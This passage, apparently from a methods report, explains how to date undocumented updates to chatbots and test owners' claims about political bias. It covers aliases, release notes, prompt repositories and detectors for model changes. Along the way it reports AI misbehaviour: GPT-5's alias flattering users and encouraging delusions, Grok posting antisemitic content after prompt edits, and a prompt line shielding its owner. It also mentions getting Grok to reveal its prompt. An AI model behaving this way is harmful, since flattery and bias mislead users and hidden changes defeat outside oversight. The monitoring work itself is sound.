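Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on September 18–21 and 23–24 it answered August 2026. On exactly those days, its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested (3.49 instead of 3.78 on a five-point scale) and as having smaller effects (3.41 instead of 3.67). On September 22, it answered January again, and its comment length and contestedness ratings returned to their usual levels.

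A model's statement about itself is weak evidence of which model it is, but Vasilyev used the cutoff answers to group the days without looking at the judgments. A permutation test on each of these three differences gave a *p*-value of 0.0004 or less. He concludes that the company probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. It was apparently not the coming Sonnet 5.5, whose answers gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared on September 28. Sonnet's scores for the presidential actions changed little, so this unannounced change showed little sign of a political slant.

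#### Mistral

On September 27, the incognito mode in Mistral's interface became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. The account had moved to a new version of the product. The average comment on an action grew from 31 to 90 characters, confidence in the action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and the average size of those scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. For five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than every daily value before it.

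This was a clear step, but the average difference between two dates kept growing as the dates got further apart, because more pairs fell on opposite sides of the switch. That average alone could make the step look like a steady drift. Mistral's release notes give September 14 as the start of the phased migration, but using that date would put the change 13 days too early for this account.

#### Claude Opus 5

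The change in Opus 5 was a brief, intermittent reversal. On September 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21, the model gave more neutral judgments at both effort settings. Scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, and confidence fell by about half a point. The share of actions scored exactly zero was 8 percent at the high setting and 14 percent at the maximum setting, compared with 0.3 and 2.5 percent on the other days before September 22. Comment length and the model's stated knowledge cutoff did not change.

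Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and from that day Opus 5 answered at its usual level again. The published system prompt for Opus 5 had only one version, dated July 24, so no documented prompt change explains the episode. Vasilyev does not know the cause, but he concludes that it lay in something the two settings shared, because they moved together.

He had picked out the five days by looking at the results, so testing them against the rest would have exaggerated the evidence. Instead, he compared all nine days before the release with all 21 days from the release onward. Although this put four ordinary days in the first group, 11 of 12 quantities still differed at the 5 percent level. One weakness of the test is that it treats the days as interchangeable, when neighbouring days may resemble each other. But the large rise in zero scores at both settings makes chance an unlikely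 explanation.

Weekly testing could have missed the whole episode, because Opus 5 answered normally on Sunday, September 13, and again on Sunday, September 20. An analyst who started on September 15 would have seen unusually neutral scores for most of the first week, and could then have mistaken the return to normal on September 22, the day of a new release, for the onset of a stronger preference for Democratic administrations.

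## Building a dated record of model updates

After writing down an interval for the onset, the analyst lists the known changes to the chatbot and when each one reached the product that answered the questions. Many of the dates companies publish refer to something else, such as the end of the training data or the day a web page appeared.

### What the dates attached to a model mean

Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*. Its full name in the API, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, contains a third date, September 29, 2025. The date in such a name can be the release date. For example, Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name ends in 20250805, launched on August 5, 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*.

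Each kind of date supports a different conclusion:

| Date | What it tells the analyst |
|---|---|
| End of the training data | The main training text contains nothing later, though post-training may have continued for months |
| Date in a snapshot's name | The company had finished the weights by then |
| Announcement or release note | The company had made the change public, but some users may have received it earlier or later |
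| Start and end of a rollout | Each user's chatbot changed at some point in between |
| Change of an alias | Programs that used the alias began to reach a different model |
| Retirement | The old name stops working or leads to another model |

A snapshot's date is most useful for ruling out causes. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and named the snapshot grok-4-0709. If X was using that snapshot and xAI had not changed it, nothing Musk posted on July 10 can have influenced its weights. The overnight change in the answer about Western civilization would then have come from the prompt, live search or another component, or from chance.

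The date of an alias change is often less exact. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* says the company moves aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of its release. An analyst who questions the model through an alias should therefore record the change as a week-long range, unless the API's responses show when the switch happened.

APIs also return dates, which can look more precise than they are. Anthropic describes the created_at field as the time of a model's release, but warns that it may contain a placeholder if the date is unknown. An example in xAI's *Inference API* gives grok-420-reasoning a creation time of 1768003200, which is exactly midnight UTC on January 10, 2026. It looks like someone entered that date rather than a computer recording the time, and it doesn't show when Grok's users got the model.

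### What companies promise about names

Some names stay with one model while others move to newer ones:

| Company | Names that can move | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5 | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, claude-sonnet-4-6 |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-chat-latest | gpt-5-2025-08-07 |
| Google | Auto-updated Gemini aliases | Versioned Gemini names |
| xAI | grok-4, grok-4-latest | grok-4-0709 |

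From the 4.6 generation on, a Claude model name without a date refers to a single snapshot, and Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. For earlier models, an undated name is an alias. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that the newer names can switch to a different snapshot. Even *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to their models, lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage.

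OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Google's aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model, according to the documentation that Abraham and Bucknall quote. The table's rules for xAI come from Glama's *Migrating to New Models*, a third-party copy of a migration guide. In that guide, grok-4-latest means the newest version, possibly with new features, and grok-4 means the latest stable version, so the model behind even that plain name can change.

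Companies sometimes announce these moves. An October 14 entry in xAI's *Release Notes* records that grok-voice-latest now points to Grok Voice 3.0, a change that automatically upgrades anyone using the alias. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. But Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies they examined publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

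An analyst can build a dated record of model updates by saving xAI's model list every day. The list includes each model's aliases. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to xAI's documentation, the alias field appeared there on June 16, 2026. If an alias moves from one model's entry to another's, the analyst can use the saved lists to date the move to within a day.

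Even a fixed model name doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior. Anthropic's promise covers weights and configuration, but infrastructure bugs in 2025 made Claude's answers worse without any intended change to the model. The promise also applies to names in the API, so it doesn't rule out the apparent switch that Vasilyev saw behind "Sonnet 5" in the chat interface. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety documents.

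Better proof is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An analyst who saves the hash can return to the same version later.

### Release notes, model cards and retirements

Release notes are good evidence that a new model became available, but much weaker evidence of changes to an existing one. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample keep a public changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. One person scored the companies and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual counts might shift a little, but the gap between the documentation of launches and of behaviour changes is large.

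A well-documented release can also introduce a slant that its notes don't mention. In its entry for Opus 4.1, Anthropic describes an incremental update with better capabilities and performance and adds that developers can't set two particular sampling controls at once, but it says nothing about the model's political answers.

Companies disclose even less about updates to the apps that most people use. Of the seven companies in the sample with both an API and a comparable chatbot, none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. An analyst can therefore use xAI's release notes to date a model's arrival in the API, but needs other evidence to establish when Grok on X began using it.

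Model cards, in which companies report a model's tests and limitations, don't always make clear which version produced a score. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't connect them to a dated snapshot. Anthropic states that it tested the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. To use a model card's bias score as the "before" measurement, an analyst would need to know which version it came from.

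Companies can also revise or remove these documents. When xAI added a page for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it removed the one for Grok 4.5, according to Tech Dev Notes. The Internet Archive may still have a copy. If one archived copy lacks a sentence and the next includes it, the company published the sentence between the dates of the two copies, although the change it describes may have happened earlier or later.

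Retirement notices show how long an old model will remain available for comparison, though another host may keep it longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days longer. But moving to another host can change the answers. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not. If possible, the analyst should question the model on both hosts before the retirement to measure the difference. It may already be too late to do this for Grok, since the third-party list *xAI models* shows both Grok 3 and grok-4-0709 as retired.

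A retired model name can also keep working but point to a different model. Groq, another hosting company, sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. The analyst's program would run without an error, and the series would continue under the old name with the newer model's answers.

### What a prompt repository can date

xAI's grok-prompts repository contains the wording of many of Grok's system prompts, which release notes rarely include. Each change arrives as a commit, a saved edit with a timestamp. Git, the software behind the repository, records when the author wrote the edit and when someone added it to the history. Both times come from a computer's clock, and the person making the commit can set them by hand. Neither is necessarily the time at which the public could see the edit, or at which Grok began to follow it.

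Willison observed that xAI copied the prompts into the repository by hand, so a commit could come hours or days after the real change, or before it if staff published a prompt before deploying it. Time zones add a smaller uncertainty. A commit made on a Sunday evening in California has a Monday date in UTC, which might explain why reports give both July 6 and July 7 for the first prompt change of July 2025.

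To narrow the time of deployment, the analyst needs evidence from Grok itself. A user might persuade Grok to reveal its prompt, or xAI might restart an account at a known hour. Grok's answers can also help, but if the analyst uses a jump in them to decide when the new prompt took effect, the dates of the jump and the update will match automatically and are no longer independent.

The repository can also be incomplete. It lacks the line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, and xAI never published the altered prompt behind the "white genocide" replies of May 2025. The company may add other instructions before a conversation reaches the model. A commit is therefore good evidence that xAI wrote particular words, but Grok's instructions may have changed without one.

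Prompt Detective, the test used in *Don't Change My View*, can partly check whether the published prompt is complete. The analyst could run that prompt through the API and compare the answers with those of Grok on X. If the test finds no difference in a large sample, the published text probably includes most of what matters for those questions. A difference is harder to interpret, because Grok on X may also have live search, another model version or different settings.

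Anthropic's prompt notes are easier to use because they list each prompt's date and model. But they omit the prompts for some chats, so a prompt change could still explain the unusually neutral judgments that Vasilyev recorded, even though the notes have no new entry for Opus 5 in September 2026.

### An API name whose behaviour reversed

Some updates appear in none of these documents. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found what looks like a very large undocumented update. In early October 2025 they tested gpt-5-chat-latest with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania and similar subjects. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. They compared the results with SpiralBench benchmark results for the same API name from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch.

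In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting help. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. A pinned version of GPT-5 graded the conversations. GPT-4o was also in both tests and behaved about the same both times, so a change in the grading or in the simulated user is unlikely to explain the shift.

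The exact size of the reversal is less certain. Human graders, who scored the October conversations but not the August ones, found 2.6 times as much positive as negative behaviour, a much smaller ratio than the automatic grader's. As Kaplan points out, studies like this one do not report the smallest change they could detect, though that matters less when the result is a complete reversal.

OpenAI designed the alias gpt-5-chat-latest to follow ChatGPT, so it could change the underlying model without breaking any promise. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that behaviour can change dramatically while the version remains the same. Their result still shows that answers collected under an alias can change dramatically while the alias stays the same. There were only two tests, about seven weeks apart, so the change could have come on any day between them or in several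 smaller steps.

### Detecting changes from a single token

More frequent testing would narrow the interval, but repeating long conversations every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues get a much cheaper signal by sending a model the single letter "x" and asking for one token in return. Some APIs also report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the software uses to draw its answer. Retraining usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift these probabilities even when the training had nothing to do with the letter x.

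The probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests before comparing two periods:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

*a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in either period. Suppose one token's probability falls from 50 to 45 percent and another's rises from 30 to 36 percent. Their log probabilities change by 0.11 and 0.18, so *S* is about 0.14. Shuffling the responses between the periods shows whether chance could easily produce a value that large.

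The API returns the probabilities directly, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate them by counting answers. Counting would take about 1,560 answers from each period to detect a fall from 50 to 45 percent with 80 percent power.

The method is also cheap. A request averages about 1.4 input tokens and one output token, so at assumed prices of $3 and $12 per million tokens, hourly requests cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint (one model offered by one provider). A method that compares longer texts would cost $146. The one-token method was also more accurate in a benchmark of deliberately altered open models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it scored the changed one higher 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the method using longer texts. It could detect a single step of extra training.

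Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, each time comparing two neighbouring windows of 24 responses. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 is large, roughly what results when the typical token's probability changes by a factor of 2.7. The live monitoring was therefore less sensitive than the benchmark, and they probably missed many small changes.

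They suspected 37 changes, distributed very unevenly among the ten providers. The table shows six of them:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The results are therefore strong evidence that hosting companies change how they run other developers' models, but much weaker evidence about companies that change their own chatbots. The three exceptions include one change to xAI's grok-4 and one to the GPT-4o hosted on Azure.

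Finding no changes at OpenAI is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the company never makes them. If changes arrive independently at a constant rate, zero in 6.9 years is compatible with up to about 0.4 a year per endpoint. For xAI, one change in 2.8 years is compatible with anywhere from almost none to two a year. If the naming rules in the migration guide applied to the grok-4 endpoint, xAI was free to move that name to another version.

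The changes also remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer questions in the summer of 2025 about earlier suspected changes.

Companies can make this monitoring harder. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent to its GPT-4.1 models through the service OpenRouter if they asked for fewer than 16 output tokens. Chauvin and colleagues could date the change to the hour, but it blocked their one-token requests through OpenRouter.

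### A method that needs only text

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 percent of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that uses only the text of the answers.

B3IT looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a temperature of zero, a model usually begins its answer to the same prompt with the same token every time. But when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one is chosen, so both appear across repeated requests. Even a slight change to the weights is then likely to break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

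The researchers find these prompts by trying random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They sample up to five of these 50 times each as a reference, and later ask each one three more times. For each prompt they calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares of the answers. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces only one of them, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

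With only three repeats, an unchanged 50–50 tie gives the same token every time in a quarter of checks. But if the five prompts vary independently, this will happen on all five only about once in a thousand checks, which is why B3IT averages the distances across prompts.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. One has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Anyone still using the old name, which looks like a fixed version, got answers from the new model. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts and may be related to a similar redirection at Together AI on January 23, but this connection is a guess.

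The confirmed case shows that B3IT can detect a real change in a commercial service, but not how often its alarms are right or how many changes it missed. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of only $0.52 a year per endpoint, so the definition of a persistent change is a bigger limitation than cost. A change counted as persistent only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four, a rule that would miss changes as close together as xAI's updates to Grok in July 2025.

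### After an alarm

These detectors can show that something changed, but not that the chatbot's opinions did, because the letter "x" has nothing to do with Musk or taxes. In one of the 37 cases, at the host Chutes, the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

The alarms do not show what changed either. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether resellers provide the models they advertise by repeatedly asking a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because each model tends to pick certain options. The test sometimes raised an alarm when only the configuration had changed. They conclude that this kind of test alone cannot distinguish a different model from added search, tools or other changes to the service.

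Detecting no change in a model's API does not prove that the app is unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues cite Grok's 2025 prompt incidents as a reason for monitoring, but they sent their requests to APIs. A system prompt edit made only to X's version of Grok would normally leave xAI's API unchanged, so their method would have missed it.

An alarm is most useful as a signal to ask the full set of political questions immediately, in both the API and the app. If the answers have changed since the last scheduled round, the alarm may narrow the interval in which they changed from a week to a day, provided it came from the same product. If they haven't, the analyst should still record the alarm, because it may explain a later break in the series.

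Each entry in the finished record needs the affected product and account, the earliest and latest times the change could have taken effect, the component that changed, if known, and a saved copy of the evidence. The entry for gpt-5-chat-latest would give a range of mid-August to early October 2025 and list the component as "unknown". The analyst should keep "unknown" even if the owner made a remark in September that hinted at what had changed.

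## Treating the owner's statements as dated predictions

The log of the owner's statements is most useful when the analyst treats each one as a prediction. If Musk writes that he is fixing Grok, the analyst works out how its answers should change and checks this against later measurements. The log should also include promises that came to nothing, because without them every promise would seem to have come true.

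### What to record

Each entry needs the speaker, the exact time and the original words. The analyst then codes the topic, the direction of the promised change, any mechanism the speaker named, and any deadline. The analyst also notes whether the remark came before or after the behaviour.

News reports are often unreliable about when a statement was made. LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 will add missing information* dates Musk's promise to retrain Grok to June 21, 2025, while Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, dates it to June 20. Both can be right, depending on the time zone. Reports give three different dates for a Musk post about Grok 4.20. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reproduces it with a date of Tuesday, February 17, 2026. Futurism places it on a Wednesday, and a Fox News article of March 2 places it in the previous week.

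The identification number of a post on X settles such questions. This formula turns it into the time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970:

time = ⌊ID / 2²²⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

ForkLog's *Grok, "improved", grows more politicised and contentious* reproduces a post of July 4, 2025, in which Musk said Grok had improved. The post's ID, 1941065229926060487, encodes the time it was posted, 09:23 UTC, or 2:23 a.m. in California.

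Reports can also make a vague remark sound firmer than it was. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. The Decoder reports that Musk promised to fix this. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* quotes him as writing "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media," and then "Working on it." He did not say what he was working on or when it would be ready. Even direct quotations can be wrong. New England Public Media (2025) quotes Musk as promising to fix the "Western civilization" answer "by morning", but he had written "in the morning", a later deadline.

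Who made a statement also matters. IBTimes UK's headline credits Musk with the claim that Grok is the only "unwoke" AI. The phrase "the only non-woke AI in existence" comes from an xAI spokesperson quoted by Fox News. Musk's own post, which both outlets reproduce, makes a narrower claim.

If the speaker names a mechanism, the analyst can estimate how soon to expect a result. After a promise to edit Grok's prompt, the analyst might expect different answers the next morning, but retraining would take longer.

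### Complaints, promises, boasts and denials

A complaint shows which answer the owner dislikes, but often not which one he would prefer. When he makes a promise, he also says that a change is coming. A boast is a claim that the change has already happened, so the analyst can test it the same day, ideally by asking the old and new versions the same questions. The boast came after the update, so it can't have caused it, but it shows that the owner knew of the update and approved.

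In a denial, the company admits the behaviour but rejects responsibility for it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the February 2025 prompt line that shielded Musk and Trump. Grok's answers cannot show whether Musk was involved, but they can show whether the behaviour stopped quickly and did not return, as one would expect after a genuine lapse.

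Part of a log for Grok might look like this, with dates in UTC where known:

| Date | Words | Type | Mechanism | Direction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI: an employee made an unapproved change | Denial | Prompt | None | None |
| June 2025 | Musk: "Major fail"; "Working on it" | Complaint and promise | None | Less blame on the right (implied) | None |
| June 21, 2025 | Musk: "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" | Promise | Retraining | None stated | None |
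| July 4, 2025, 09:23 | Musk: "improved @Grok significantly" | Boast | None | None | Already done |
| February 17, 2026 | Musk: "The only AI that doesn't equivocate" | Boast | New model | More direct than rivals | Already done |

The "implied" direction in the second row is a judgment, and someone who has seen Grok's later answers can easily choose the direction that matches them. Two people who haven't seen those answers should therefore code the remarks separately and compare results.

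### The promise to retrain Grok

In the June 21 post, Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, "maybe we should call it 4", to rewrite human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and "Then retrain on that." He gave no deadline and no political direction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* connects the plan with his complaint about "legacy media", which makes a move away from mainstream sources the most natural reading. On that day an analyst could have written down four predictions:

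1. xAI releases the new model.
2. xAI uses it to produce a rewritten body of knowledge that departs from mainstream sources.
3. xAI trains a later model on the result.
4. That later model leans further right than its predecessors, even without a system prompt.

The first came true 18 days later, when xAI launched Grok 4, but a launch is not evidence of a slant.

The second prediction partly came true. Grokipedia, which xAI's model wrote, launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, according to Koch and Posztos. It is the closest visible product to the rewrite Musk promised, though his post did not mention an encyclopedia. It leans further right than Wikipedia on Republican politicians, but the average difference in lean across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos matched was only 0.002, so much of the rewriting had little political effect. xAI apparently rewrote part of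 Grokipedia in March 2026, but the average difference for the same Republicans barely changed, from 0.126 in February to 0.125 in November.

The third prediction remains unconfirmed, because Grokipedia's text shows what an xAI model wrote but not what xAI later trained Grok on. The fourth had not come true by September 2025, when a New York Times analysis found that the business version of Grok, which runs without the public prompts, gave answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. For later models the evidence is ambiguous. When Timoneda asked Grok 4.3 about climate change in July 2026 without revealing a political identity, its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus. That looks nothing like the output of a model that no longer relies on mainstream sources. But its average for strongly skeptical users was 6.78, and its default answers on vaccines were also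 well below the consensus. Musk had not listed the "errors" he wanted to delete, so a supporter and a critic could each count these results as a success or a failure.

Recording the mechanism the owner described helps avoid attributing a shift to the wrong cause. Grok's answers moved to the right in early July 2025, about two weeks after the post, but the retraining it described cannot explain that shift, even though the timing fits. The plan was to rewrite human knowledge with the new model first and retrain afterwards, and xAI launched that model on July 9, when the first prompt change of that month was already in place.

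### The boast of July 4, 2025

Musk posted on July 4 that "We have improved @Grok significantly" and that users "should notice a difference". Amin (2025) pointed out in *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* that Musk did not specify what had changed. That day, readers could predict only that Grok's answers after 09:23 UTC would differ from its earlier ones. A shift to the left, a shift to the right or a more cheerful tone would all have fulfilled that prediction.

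It is unclear whether even this came true on time. xAI's published prompt changed two or three days later, and MS NOW noted that Musk's claim came before the change. He may have announced the update early, or xAI may have made an unpublished change by July 4. The Times reconstruction cannot show which happened because it used the published prompts, but Grok's public replies might. Based on that month's collection rate, Migliarini and colleagues' dataset should include about 1,200 conversations from the two days after the post, although only some will concern politics.

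The timing of Amin's article helps show whether xAI changed the prompt on Sunday, July 6, or Monday, July 7. The article appeared at 8:26 on Monday morning in India, which was 7:56 on Sunday evening in California. Its headline already mentions Grok's praise for Project 2025 and its remarks about "Jewish execs". Unless the site rewrote the headline later, Grok gave those answers before Monday in the United States, so whatever caused them came before the Monday date that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also places the update on the holiday weekend.

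Musk's June complaint allows a more specific prediction than his July boast, namely that Grok would stop blaming the right for most political violence and that its answers would generally move to the right. The first part came true with the July 6 prompt, but Grok's changed answer is weak evidence of a general shift because Musk had publicly complained about that question.

The record on the other questions is mixed. The prediction plainly failed when the answers briefly moved to the left after the antisemitic posts, a shift that heise online calls significant. Most of the July 11 answers had moved to the right, but roughly one in three still contradicted the prediction. According to Private Eye, Musk conceded that month that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes.

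The move to the left does match xAI's statement about banning hate speech, which CBS News dates to July 9. But the log also contains Musk's complaint, so a move in either direction would have matched one of the two. The analyst has to decide beforehand whether a new statement replaces an older one or applies to a different set of questions.

The temporary move to the left can also make the next change look bigger. The Decoder contrasts Grok's July 8 answer that there are "potentially infinite" genders with its July 11 answer that scientifically there are only two. If the July 8 answer came from the version that had just moved to the left, part of the difference is a return to Grok's position of a few days earlier.

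### "The only non-woke AI"

On February 17, 2026, Musk posted that Grok 4.20 was "The only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land." This is a much better prediction than the July boast because it specifies the question, the model and the kind of answer, and anyone with access to the chatbots could test it that day.

Musk's own evidence did not support the claim. He posted screenshots of chatbots answering whether the country is on stolen land. As Fox News describes them, ChatGPT's "short answer" was yes, Claude ultimately said yes too, and only Gemini called the matter complex. Grok said no, but with qualifications. Futurism quotes it as saying that the country is "not simply 'on stolen land'", followed by remarks about treaties, warfare and migration. Fox News describes two more comparisons that users shared. Only Grok directly answered whether Trump is racist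 (it said no). On whether he was right to authorize a strike on Iran, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no. People promoting Grok had picked all three comparisons, and it was the only chatbot to take a clear position in just one of them.

The spokesperson's claim of the "only non-woke AI in existence" is harder to score because "woke" has no agreed measure. One reasonable reading is that Grok gives left-leaning answers less often than any rival and no more often than right-leaning ones. In the Washington Post test of June 2026, Grok gave one-sidedly left-leaning answers half as often as OpenAI's model, which partly supports the comparison with rivals. But it gave them slightly more often than one-sidedly right-leaning ones, so the second part narrowly failed. The word "only" was doubtful from the start, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored one point higher than Grok 4 for even-handedness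 in Anthropic's test of November 2025.

Later versions of Grok equivocated often. In Timoneda's study, Grok 4.3 took no position in most of its answers on abortion, while OpenAI's model engaged with users of every political identity. This does not refute a boast about Grok 4.20, but readers should not extend it to later versions.

Timoneda notes that the change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 fits Musk's public statements. The fit is loose. Every remark in the table from June 2025 onwards falls between the release of Grok 3 and the test of Grok 4.3, so a rightward move at any time in that period would fit at least one of them. Finke and Casper did test Grok 4.20, and found that it favoured xAI in stories about corporate scandals more strongly than Grok 4.3 did. An analyst would not have expected that from any of the logged remarks.

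### Why a promise made in advance counts for more

When an owner promises a change in advance, the analyst can fix the topic, direction and deadline before seeing the chatbot's answers, which can then prove the prediction wrong. An analyst who starts from a changed answer can search years of posts until one fits. After the July 2025 update, for example, Grok told users that "cis" is a slur but that the R-word is not. MS NOW noted that the view on "cis" seems to match the policy of Musk's platform. The resemblance is worth recording, but neither word appears in the logged remarks, and Musk has expressed so many opinions that some change in Grok was likely to resemble one of them.

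Even a promise made in advance is less useful as a prediction if its wording is vague. Soon after Grok's launch in 2023, Musk vowed "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to Futurism. He set no date for the result and did not define neutral. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Democrats and Republicans rated the answers of xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of any company's, after OpenAI's. This suggests that users did not see Grok as neutral, but without ratings of the 2023 version, nobody can tell how far it had moved.

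When a promise has no deadline, the analyst has to set one in advance. Two weeks for a prompt fix and six months for retraining would be reasonable. Under that rule, the promise of June 21, 2025 expired on December 21, with Grokipedia online and the retraining unconfirmed. The entry would still count as a missed deadline if evidence of retraining appeared a year later. Musk can be specific about timing. On July 10, 2025, he wrote that Tesla's cars would have Grok no later than the following week, according to CBS News.

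Allowing more time for each promise because an owner is usually late makes chance matches more likely, especially if the owner posts often. If the owner promises a fix every two weeks and has two weeks to deliver, a promise is open every day of the year, so any change in the chatbot's answers will follow one. The analyst should then score every promise, report how many succeeded, and count each change toward only one promise.

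### Commitments from other companies

The same method works on most companies' statements about political bias, even though these don't involve an owner's personal opinions. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), dated October 9, OpenAI made a promise and also claimed that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than earlier models. OpenAI tested the models with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded all the answers, including its own, for faults such as one-sided coverage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case scores of the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, so a 30 percent reduction would be only about 0.03 or 0.04.

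OpenAI promised to invest in improvements "over the coming months" and share the results. An analyst could have restated this as a prediction that by April 2026 a newer model would score lower for bias than GPT-5 on the same questions with the same grader. In early March a spokesperson told Fox News that political bias "continues to decline with newer models" and that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses were biased. OpenAI had given the same upper limit in October, so the figure cannot show a decline.

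Independent results are less favorable to OpenAI, but they measure something different. OpenAI's stated standard is that a model's reasoning should stay neutral whichever way a question is slanted. In July 2026 Timoneda found that OpenAI's model adapted its position on abortion to each user's politics. Timoneda's users revealed their views earlier in the conversation and then all asked the same question, whereas OpenAI slanted the questions themselves. The model could therefore have met OpenAI's standard on the company's own test and still failed Timoneda's.

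Anthropic's commitment is easier for outsiders to check. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 13, 2025), Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. It named two mechanisms, the system prompt and a stage of training that rewards certain character traits. It also published its test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. The commitment has no deadline, but it implies that later Claude models should do about as well. A one-point drop would not refute this, because Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by somewhat more than the reported confidence intervals.

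The same test provides a dated baseline for checking promises that other companies may make. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent, so a later version could improve a lot, while a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 97 percent, could improve very little. An analyst repeating the test would need to keep the original settings, since Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without them.

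Published measurements can also change after an analyst has logged them. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28 percent of its responses, then corrected the figure to 35 percent on November 24. An analyst who compared the original figure with a later model's score could have seen a seven-point improvement even if the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

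## Separating live search from changes to the model

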